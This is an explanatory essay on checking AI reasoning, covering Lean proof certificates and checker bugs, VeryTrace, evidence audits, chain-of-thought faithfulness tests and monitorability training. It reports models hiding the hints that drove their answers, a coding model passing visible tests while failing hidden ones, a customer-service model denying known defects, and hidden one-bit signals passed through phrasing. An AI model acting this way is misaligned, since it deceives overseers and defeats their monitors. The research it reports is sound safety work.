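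People rarely write the expressions out in full. Lean includes a lot of software that searches for steps and fills in details, and an AI system may supply the rest. The kernel, a small program, then checks the finished proof from scratch, so a fault in the tools that built the proof cannot make a false theorem pass. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that everything that builds proofs is untrusted by design. An attacker could bypass it anyway and send a bad proof straight to the kernel. The trusted base is therefore small, consisting mainly of the kernel, the axioms, and the compiler and computer used to run the kernel.

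In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each used this method to refute the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture about a problem called 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition mentions three variables and holds if at least one of them has the required value, and the problem is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI's model found one that, for m conditions, needs only about

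(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The ratio log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever c anyone proposes, the exponent eventually falls below cn, and the hypothesis is false.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he had not verified the proof himself, but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". OpenAI had published a Lean proof alongside its paper, though for a slightly weaker bound. Anthropic's own refutation and the simpler versions posted by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali gave further reason for confidence. The page for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal Claude model, describes the text as primarily AI-generated, and gives the level of human understanding as "some parts". Nobody had to explain the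 model's activations or read its chain of thought to find out whether the theorem was true.

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code, which uses certificates for software in the same way. A supplier ships a program with a formal proof that it obeys a stated safety policy, such as never writing outside its own area of memory. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. This would help Leahy's user, who could not read GPT-17's code, if somebody had stated a policy that covered what the user feared. Byron Cook, a vice president at Amazon, says in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* that his team has proved the correctness of the company's authorisation engine and cryptographic code. When AI agents change that code, Amazon can check the changes with the same proof tools.

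### When the checker itself is wrong

A small trusted base can still contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a programming error. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated error. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the kernel error could be exploited even through comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for suspicious proofs.

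The developers responded by adding checkers and proving one of them correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The official kernel checks the proof, which assumes that standard set theory is consistent. Compiler errors could still cause trouble, so a version in a second programming language guards against them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that mathematicians turned to con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a flaw in Lean unless someone told it to.

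Formal proofs are also becoming so large that checking them can require expensive hardware. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes a 13-million-line proof that Claude wrote over 11 days, largely on its own, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* confirms that it uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps. The mathematician who reviewed it for Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) ran out of memory and could check it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

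### Turning written reasoning into something a program can run

Most reasoning traces are in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. *VeryTrace* translates as much of each trace as possible into a form that a program can execute and leaves the rest to a language model.

A model first solves a problem in numbered steps and names the premises of each step. A second model reads only the problem and lists its starting facts, its standing assumptions and the constraints that a solution must meet. It does not see the reasoning, because a model that had seen it might leave out a constraint that the reasoning violates. A third model receives the problem, this list and the written steps, and converts the steps into the formal version.

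In that version, the trace is a series of changes to a state, which is a table of variables and their current values. Each step takes a state and some premises and produces a new state and a claim:

(s_t, P_t) → (s_{t+1}, φ_{t+1}).

In the invoice example, the first state would contain net = 1,000 and rate = 0.18. Line 4 would become a COMPUTE step with the expression "tax = net × rate", which adds tax = 180 to the table and produces the claim that the tax is 180. Line 6, which applies the company's payment rules, would become a DEDUCE step. A DEDUCE step must name its rule of inference, such as "A implies B, and A is true, so B is true". An ASSUME step brings in an item from the list of facts and assumptions, and a CONCLUDE step states the answer.

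An ordinary program checks that every premise refers to an earlier claim, recalculates the COMPUTE steps, and tests any constraint written as an executable condition, such as total ≤ 5,000. If the trace gave the tax as 190, the program would get 180 and reject the step. A language model judges the DEDUCE and ASSUME steps, the constraints written only as sentences, and whether the answer follows from the claims. If a check fails, the model that wrote the trace gets feedback on which step was at fault and tries again, for up to five rounds.

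*VeryTrace* reports results on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition; 300 tasks from LLM-BabyBench, in which the model plans a robot's route across a grid; and CLUTRR, which requires working out how people in a story are related. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking got right alone, with Chain-of-Verification (a method in which the model questions its own answer), and with VeryTrace.

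| Task | Alone | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace | Calculation checks that a program could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| LLM-BabyBench | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% | 62–71% |
| CLUTRR | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 2.8% |

The gain on AIME is two more problems out of 30, so the robot tasks are better evidence. On CLUTRR, where a program could run almost none of the checks, the formal version did no better than self-questioning. When the researchers replaced the program's checks with a language model's judgement, the score fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on AIME and from 82% to 77% on the largest grids, though it rose by one point on the smallest. A weaker model, Llama-3.3-70B, improved from 3.3% to 26.7% on AIME, but the stronger Qwen model did the translating and judging for it and may have helped in ways other than catching errors.

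In a separate test on school arithmetic, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of flawed traces and rejected 11.4% of sound ones. That is useful for improving answers, but far from the guarantee that a Lean proof gives. Repeated attempts could also weaken the check. If a model never corrected its mistake and each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of passing, VeryTrace would accept a flawed trace within five rounds about 40% of the time.

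### Removing the evidence

A program that recalculates the tax cannot tell whether the tax table really says 18%. The audit in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, whose verifier labels each claim against the passages it cites, also tests how much those passages contribute. It blanks them out and has the verifier judge the claim again. Let p₁ be the verifier's probability for the claim with the evidence, p₀ its probability without, and o the confidence that the model stated. The audit flags the step if

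KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) < KL(o ‖ p₀),

where KL(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how much evidence it takes to move a probability from b to a.

Suppose the model states the 18% rate with 90% confidence. The verifier assigns the claim a probability of 5% when the tax table is blank and 60% when it is visible. The table supplies about 1.7 bits of evidence, but 90% confidence requires about 3.4, so the audit flags the line. It would also flag a claim to which the verifier assigned the same probability with or without the cited passage, because the passage would have supplied no evidence.

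On artificial tasks in which a small model, Mistral-7B, had to recall a value from far back in a text, its answers were right 99.5% of the time when the trace passed the audit and 63.7% when the audit flagged it. The difference was smaller on a reading-comprehension test with Llama-3.1-8B (83.3% against 61.5%), and only about a fifth of the traces passed. A reviewer checking every flagged trace on that test would have read about four-fifths of all the traces and found that most of their answers were right.

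The audit hides the evidence only from the verifier, after the answering model has written its answer. It can therefore show that a passage supports a claim, but not that the answering model relied on that passage. *Attention Deficits* acknowledges that a model could reach its answer some other way and then find citations that pass the audit.

### From a sentence to its formal version

Lean and VeryTrace both check a translation, and somebody has to confirm that it means the same as the original. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. The error would be discovered because no one could prove the statement, but a mistake that made the theorem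 easier instead of false could lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

An expert can spot the zero at a glance, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means. Xena's reviewer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He also found that of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code, the code for about 38 does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if they were malicious, and warns that even the strictest checks cannot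 confirm that a statement is the intended one.

The Lean proof can also differ from the written one. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found this in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. An AI system whose only goal is to get Lean to accept its work may repair or replace an argument while formalizing it. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still true, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct, which matters to anyone who wants to use that argument as a trace.

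Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which no program can solve. No translator can therefore be right about every possible text, but an expert can still confirm a particular two-line statement, and most practical uses of Lean depend only on that. The invoice trace would be harder to translate than a theorem in some ways, because its words have no agreed definitions. For example, "the price matches the order" could mean an exact match or a match after an early-payment discount.

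### What the specification has to contain

Cook regards specifying good behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using formal checks on AI systems. Before a program can prove anything about good behaviour, someone has to write it as a specification, such as a rule that two procedures must always alternate. He says that groups of people find it difficult to agree on rules and how to interpret them, and that complex laws often contain contradictions that go unnoticed until somebody tries to settle what the laws mean. This happened at Amazon even with the company's own access policies.

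A certificate is therefore only as useful as its statement is complete in capturing what people want. The statement of the exponential-time hypothesis captures nearly all of it, because it is short, experts agree on what it means, and a hidden motive in the model could not make the theorem false. But a proof that a program from GPT-17 never writes outside its own memory would not rule out the program sending the user's files to a stranger, and a policy against that might still omit something else. The same difficulty arises for gatekeeper systems, which surround an opaque model with such checks, and for proofs about the network itself.

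A specification can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of. The model that favours familiar suppliers could attach a valid proof that the price, tax and total on every invoice are correct, and its favouritism would still go unnoticed.

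## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

An auditor could expose the invoice model's favouritism by submitting the same invoice twice, once under a familiar supplier's name and once under a stranger's. If the model approves only the familiar one and its reasoning never mentions the name, the trace omits a cause of the decision. Researchers run a similar experiment on exam questions, called a hint test. They put a clue to the answer in the prompt and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. They can also keep the prompt the same, cut short or alter the reasoning, and see whether the answer changes.

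Both methods date from 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples with a misleading pattern, such as the correct option always appearing in the same position. The pattern influenced the models' answers, but their explanations never mentioned it. Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead truncated the written reasoning, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes into it. They report in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) that models relied heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

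### Planting a hint

The best-known hint test is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which Anthropic published in April 2025. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. They asked each question with and without a hint, then looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer.

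They used six kinds of hint:

- an opinion, such as "a Stanford Professor indicates the answer is [A]"
- an earlier reply, attributed to the model, that chose the hinted option
- a symbol that marked the correct option in a series of worked examples
- made-up data about the question that included its answer
- the code of a grading program that accepted only the hinted option
- a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer

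On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised-access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained a model on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to depend more on its written reasoning and so to mention more of what influenced it. The model did mention these influences more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

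In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. One model was asked which of four things increases cancer risk and given a hint pointing to fish. It wrote a long argument for fish and never referred to the hint. Someone checking that argument might notice it was wrong, but would not learn why the model had made it.

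### The same test on newer models

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from nine developers, the newest dating from early 2026. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its influenced runs, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Developer and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

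These rates are higher than Anthropic's, but part of the difference may come from the scoring, which requires deciding whether a passing reference to "the suggested answer" counts as acknowledging the hint. When Young scored the same 10,276 responses by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of an opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The rates also depend on the type of hint. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how candid a model's reasoning is in general.

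A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it when they answer. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the answer usually wouldn't learn about the hint.

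Arav Dhoot (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5. When given a simple hint toward a wrong option, every model chose that option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose the same option with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI generally gives outside users only a summary of its models' reasoning, so GPT-5.5 may have mentioned some hints that the summary left out.

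### Cutting the reasoning short

In a truncation test, researchers stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer at once. If it already gives the same answer with the same confidence, the rest of the reasoning made no difference. Yu and colleagues turn this into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Let p_k be the probability that the model assigns to its eventual answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Then

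CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1, …, T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is built from the KL measure used in the evidence audit:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for the probabilities 0 and 1.

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 in four lines, and treat each line as one token. The first two lines give 340 and 68, the third adds them to get 408, and the fourth states the answer. If the model has to answer early, it gives 408 a probability of 0.1 after either of the first two lines and 0.9 after the third or fourth. The midpoint of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, and JS(0.1, 0.9) is 0.53, so the first two lines contribute 0.53 each. The last two contribute nothing because the probability has already reached its final value. The score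 is therefore (0.53 + 0.53 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 0.27. A model that gave 408 a probability of 0.9 from the start would score 0, even if its four lines looked like good reasoning.

The score also depends on where the decisive line falls. It would be 0.40 if the probability jumped only at the fourth line and 0.13 if it jumped only at the second. Text that adds nothing after the decisive step lowers the score, so a low CIR may mean that the model kept writing after that step.

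Yu and colleagues also measure Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), which is whether a reader can reach the answer from the reasoning alone. They delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a separate model, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The four lines would probably score 1, because the model can add 340 and 68 to get the deleted 408. "Multiply in parts, then add the parts" would score 0, because without the question the model does not know which numbers to multiply. The measure is lenient, because a reader may reach the answer even if some steps are missing.

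They applied both measures to Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The training covered 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically scored puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task of transforming grids of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate grids.

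A control experiment helps explain this. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning ended up scoring low on both measures, answering immediately was on average 5 points more accurate than the model trained to reason. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason did better by 18 points. The reward seems to have produced useful reasoning mainly where the model needed it to get the answer.

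A score near zero does not prove that the reasoning is a false account. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that a chain of thought could be an accurate transcript of a process that had already produced the answer. If a model worked out 340, 68 and 408 internally and then wrote them down, deleting the text would not change the answer, but the text would still be true. The truncation test establishes only whether the text was a cause of the answer.

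### Finding the steps that mattered

CIR gives one number for a whole chain of thought, but a checker may want to know which steps to read closely. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stop the model after each step, let it finish from there 50 times, and measure the proportion of runs that reach its original answer. They define a step's importance as the change in that proportion when the step is added.

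It is hard to tell which steps matter by reading them. In one geometry solution, the model wrote two sentences beginning "Alternatively, maybe". The first proposed rechecking the problem setup and had no effect. The second questioned the coordinates of one point, which exposed a sign error and raised the chance that the model would reach its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what the data allowed. A model trained for this task did reasonably well on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on reasoning that ended in a right one. A clerk reading a correct trace would probably also struggle to tell which lines had affected the decision.

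Resampling and truncation can give different results for the same text. If a model always multiplies 17 by 24 correctly when it can write, all 50 continuations from any point will reach 408, so no step counts as important under resampling. But the same model might be unable to answer without writing, which the truncation score would show.

When Du and colleagues switched on the longer "thinking" mode of Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses with a high chance of success from the first step to the last rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that most of the gain comes from problems that are effectively solved before the response begins. That inference seems too strong, because every continuation contained fresh reasoning. We can conclude from these figures that the model could reliably reason its way to the answer, but not that it could have reached the answer without reasoning.

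### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

Training pressure can make a model's reasoning less candid, but other training can strengthen the connection between its reasoning and its answer. Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise the low scores in their experiment.

One was a little supervised training before the reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain its reasoning on each as if teaching a student. They then trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the answers. Without these examples, average CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With 64 examples, CIR ended at about 0.4 and SR at about 0.65. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. On the grid task, the model wrote out each intermediate grid after this training.

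The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a correct answer. Raising either score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also scored the text with paraphrases of the question removed, and still found an improvement. A model could also raise its CIR by putting the decisive step later, but the more detailed reasoning they observed suggests that this was not the whole explanation. They tested only models with at most 7 billion weights, so their results do not show how well either remedy would work on the leading systems.

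Another reward does not require a correct answer at all. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose rewarding reasoning that is informative about the output. The model makes n attempts at a prompt x, producing reasoning z₁ to z_n and outputs o₁ to o_n. The reward for attempt i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))],

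where π is the model's probability for an output and |o_i| is the output's length in tokens. The formula compares how probable the output is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after the reasoning from all the attempts.

Suppose the invoice model makes two attempts at a doubtful invoice. In one, it reasons that the price matches, so it approves the invoice. In the other, it finds a mismatch and refuses. "Approve" has a probability of 0.9 after the reasoning that led to it and 0.1 after the other, so the average is 0.5. For an answer one token long, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If "approve" had a probability of 0.9 in both cases, the reward would be zero.

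This reward is based on a quantity called conditional mutual information. Anwar and colleagues prove that this quantity must be above zero for someone who reads the reasoning to predict some property of the output better than someone who reads only the prompt. But a positive value does not guarantee better prediction, because the reasoning may be informative about a different property or written in a code the reader does not understand.

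*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward to repair three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor. The monitor here is another language model that reads the reasoning. The training gives extra weight to the least informative chains of thought. It also penalises the model if the same reasoning starts to lead to different answers than before, which makes it harder to earn the reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning.

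After GPT-OSS-120B, one of the three, learned to reason briefly, a language model's rating of the coverage and legibility of its reasoning fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. This is the least striking of the results because the original loss was small.

The other two models misbehaved without revealing it in their reasoning. A coding model wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and a customer-service model denied known defects in a product.

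| Model | Misbehaviour, before | Misbehaviour, after | Share the monitor caught, before | Share the monitor caught, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer service | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying the rates together shows that undetected cheating by the coding model fell from about 85% of its programs to about 17%, and undetected denials by the customer-service model fell from about 34% to 2%. False alarms for the coding model rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Just training the coding model to write more did not work, since the monitor then caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

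These are large improvements, though the monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining cheating. Much of the gain also came because the coding model more often wrote reasoning that led to a correct program, so it had less cheating to disclose. A company would welcome that change, but it is different from teaching a model to disclose what it was already doing.

Anwar and colleagues also trained models that had not been degraded. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted whether the response would be safe with 74.6% accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe cases, up from 63.8%. Using Du and colleagues' method, they also found more chains of thought with at least one important step, but the increases were a few percentage points and the margins of error overlapped. They say further work is needed to test whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate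 attempts at evasion.

### A cause that the reasoning leaves out

A trace can score well on all these measures and still omit a cause, such as the supplier's name. Suppose the model is 10% likely to approve an invoice from a familiar supplier after two lines of reasoning and 90% likely after all six. The lines affect the decision, and a reader could reach the same decision from them, so CIR and SR are both high. But for an invoice from an unfamiliar supplier, the same six lines raise the probability only to 15%.

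The truncation test misses the influence of the supplier's name because the name is in the prompt, which stays the same while the testers shorten the reasoning. The mutual-information reward also misses it, because the reward compares attempts at the same prompt. If the name makes every attempt end in approval whatever the reasoning, the reward is close to zero whether or not the model mentions the name. Anwar and colleagues designed the reward for predicting properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats, and acknowledge that it may not suit monitoring the process that produced the output. A hint test can detect the name's influence, but only if the testers think to vary the name.

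An influence can also act through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints can work this way, using causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that bypasses it. In the cancer question, the hint might lead the model to write arguments for fish, and those arguments might then produce the answer. A truncation test would confirm that the stated reasons caused the answer, but the reasoning would still omit the hint that led the model to write them.

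This supports Zaman and Srivastava's distinction between leaving out a cause and giving a false one. They found that many chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, including more than half for some models. They also found that models mentioned hints much more often when given a larger computing budget, up to 90% of the time in some settings, and suggest that tight length limits cause many of the omissions. But Anthropic found that the chains that left out the hint were longer, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main reason Claude and R1 omit hints.

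### Easy hints and hard ones

Many researchers doubt that the hint results apply to the behaviour they worry about most. They usually object that a model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without writing anything down, whereas planning to sabotage a project takes many steps, which a model may have to write out. Anthropic raised this possibility itself, noting that its tasks were not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

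The evaluation organisation METR tested the objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems that have whole-number answers and that the model had failed ten times out of ten. This removed a weakness in the original design, where a model might guess the hinted option or solve the problem on a second attempt, and then be faulted for not mentioning a hint it had not used. METR also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, one of which gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. It then measured whether the model could work out each clue without writing out its reasoning. All three Anthropic clues it tested were trivial by this measure.

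They then examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. In only three did the model plausibly fail both to show its steps and to mention the clue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not mentioned most of Anthropic's simple hints, almost always left visible evidence of using the hard ones.

The result depends on a generous definition of faithfulness. METR counted a run as faithful if the reasoning either mentioned the clue or contained every major step in working it out. A model could pass by claiming it had seen the calculation in a dream, as long as it wrote the calculation down. When METR required a mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that the prompt may have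 led to more mentions.

METR argues that a monitor can detect when a model has used a clue even if the written reasoning doesn't fully admit it. A language model that saw the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that had used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had not. It did almost as well on trivial clues. Even with this accuracy, most flags would be false alarms if clue use were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the monitor would flag about 39 of the thousand, and only one of those would be a real case. The task may also have been unusually easy for the monitor, since an attempt to solve a very hard mathematics problem without a clue looks quite different from a calculation that starts with one.

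Dhoot's experiment supports the objection with newer models. It repeats a 2025 study by Scott Emmons and colleagues, who had tested only Google's Gemini models. A complex hint might give the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C. With hints like this, use of the hint without mentioning it almost disappeared. The largest excess over the baseline was 5 percentage points, compared with 38 for simple hints. Dhoot notes that the models may have ignored complex hints because they could not decode them or because they were less inclined to use them, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

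Anthropic's models mentioned hints less often when the questions were harder, which seems to conflict with the results from METR and Dhoot. But Anthropic made the question harder and left the hint easy, so the model could use the hint to avoid the difficult work without writing anything. METR and Dhoot made the hint itself harder to use. The results are compatible if a model tends to reveal an influence when it has to write in order to use it, and often leaves it out otherwise.

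If that is right, the objection is sound for complicated plans but does not help the invoice company. Favouring a familiar name takes no calculation, and neither does deferring to a customer's stated opinion or choosing an answer that a grading program will accept. The original hint tests are still the relevant evidence for influences like these, and they support Barez and colleagues' conclusion that a chain of thought is not enough for trustworthy interpretability.

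Models can reason candidly even when they don't need to write their steps down. Dhoot also tested five families of harder hints at three levels of difficulty, and no combination of model and hint produced concealment in more than 30% of cases, even when the model could have decoded the hint silently. Further training might remove these written steps, since the models did not need them.

How hard a hint is to decode also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could decode hints that required multi-digit multiplication without writing anything, while most of the other models Dhoot tested needed their chain of thought. A hint that one model has to work out in writing may therefore not show up in the written reasoning of a more capable model.

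## How much reasoning can go unwritten

Whether a hint shows up in a model's written reasoning depends partly on how much the model can work out before writing anything. One measure of the size of the opaque part is the difficulty of the problems the model can solve without writing. Researchers also count the network's weights, the sequential computing steps possible between written tokens, and the bits that pass from one step to the next. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, so a claim to have shrunk the black box means little until we know which one was used.

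### Counting weights

The number of weights is the easiest figure to find and a reasonable measure of how much there is to explain. A network with 27 billion 16-bit weights fills 54 gigabytes, and a complete account of it would have to cover what all those weights do.

A model's number of weights is a poor guide to how much thinking fits into one pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits on the serial depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, meaning the number of elementary operations that have to run one after another. The limit is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion weights and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the weights but only 2.6 times the depth, because most of the extra weights are used in parallel. A model with more weights can even have less depth. Mixture-of-experts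 networks have many weights but send each token through only some of them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that they probably have less depth than ordinary networks.

### Why a standard transformer has to write

Suppose a toy transformer has to do ten rounds of doubling a number and subtracting 3, starting from 4. The results are 5, 7, 11, 19, 35, 67, 131, 259, 515 and 1,027. If the transformer has four layers and each can do one round, it gets as far as 19 in a single pass.

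The network needs the 19 at its first layer to continue, but the 19 is at the top layer. Later tokens can use an earlier activation only at a layer above the one that produced it, so the model has to write the 19 to return it to the first layer. The second pass then reaches 259, and the third reaches 1,027. The model has had to write two intermediate results, 19 and 259, and a reader can check both.

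The limit applies to the number of steps in the model's method, which may be much smaller than the number a person would take. After n rounds, the result of this task is always 3 + 2^n × (start − 3). A model that has learned this formula can calculate 2^10, multiply it by 1 and add 3, which would fit into a single pass of the same four layers, so the model would not need to write out any steps.

### Seventeen bits or 131,072

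A written token carries very little information compared with the activations that produced it. If the vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, choosing one of them conveys at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits,

or about 17. The activations at the top of a large network might be a vector, or list, of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each, which can hold

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits.

Writing out that vector in full would take about 7,900 tokens. Some proposed designs skip the token and feed the vector straight back into the first layer, which widens the channel about 7,900-fold.

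Both figures are maximums, and a model may use much less. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so each token usually conveys only a few bits, and the last digits of an activation may be little more than rounding noise. But a network that used only one per cent of the vector's capacity could still pass on about 80 times as much information as a token can.

A standard transformer already has a wide opaque channel, too. The 17-bit limit applies only to information that returns to the bottom layer. Later tokens can read earlier activations directly at every layer, and with 60 layers of this width, each token leaves up to 7.9 million bits for them to read. This channel can't support reasoning of unlimited length because information moves up a layer each time it passes through, and the number of layers is finite.

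Even a narrow channel lets a model pass on a small amount of hidden information. For example, whether the invoice comes from a familiar supplier is a single bit. A model could convey it by choosing between two equally natural phrases, and no reader would notice.

### Opaque serial depth

The number of layers roughly indicates how many steps fit between two written tokens, but some kinds of layer do more successive work than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. They break the network's calculation into elementary operations on at most two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and count the operations along the longest path from input to output. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three steps, because a computer can add them in four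 pairs, add the results in two pairs, and then add the last two.

They illustrate this with a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units, and puts out one number. A unit in the first layer takes two steps: it multiplies the input by a weight, then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. A unit in the second layer takes four steps, because it multiplies four numbers by their weights at once (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps), and replaces a negative sum with zero (one step). The output takes three steps, one of multiplication and two of addition. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

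A cleverer arrangement might compute the same function in fewer steps, so the definition takes the best one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P)).

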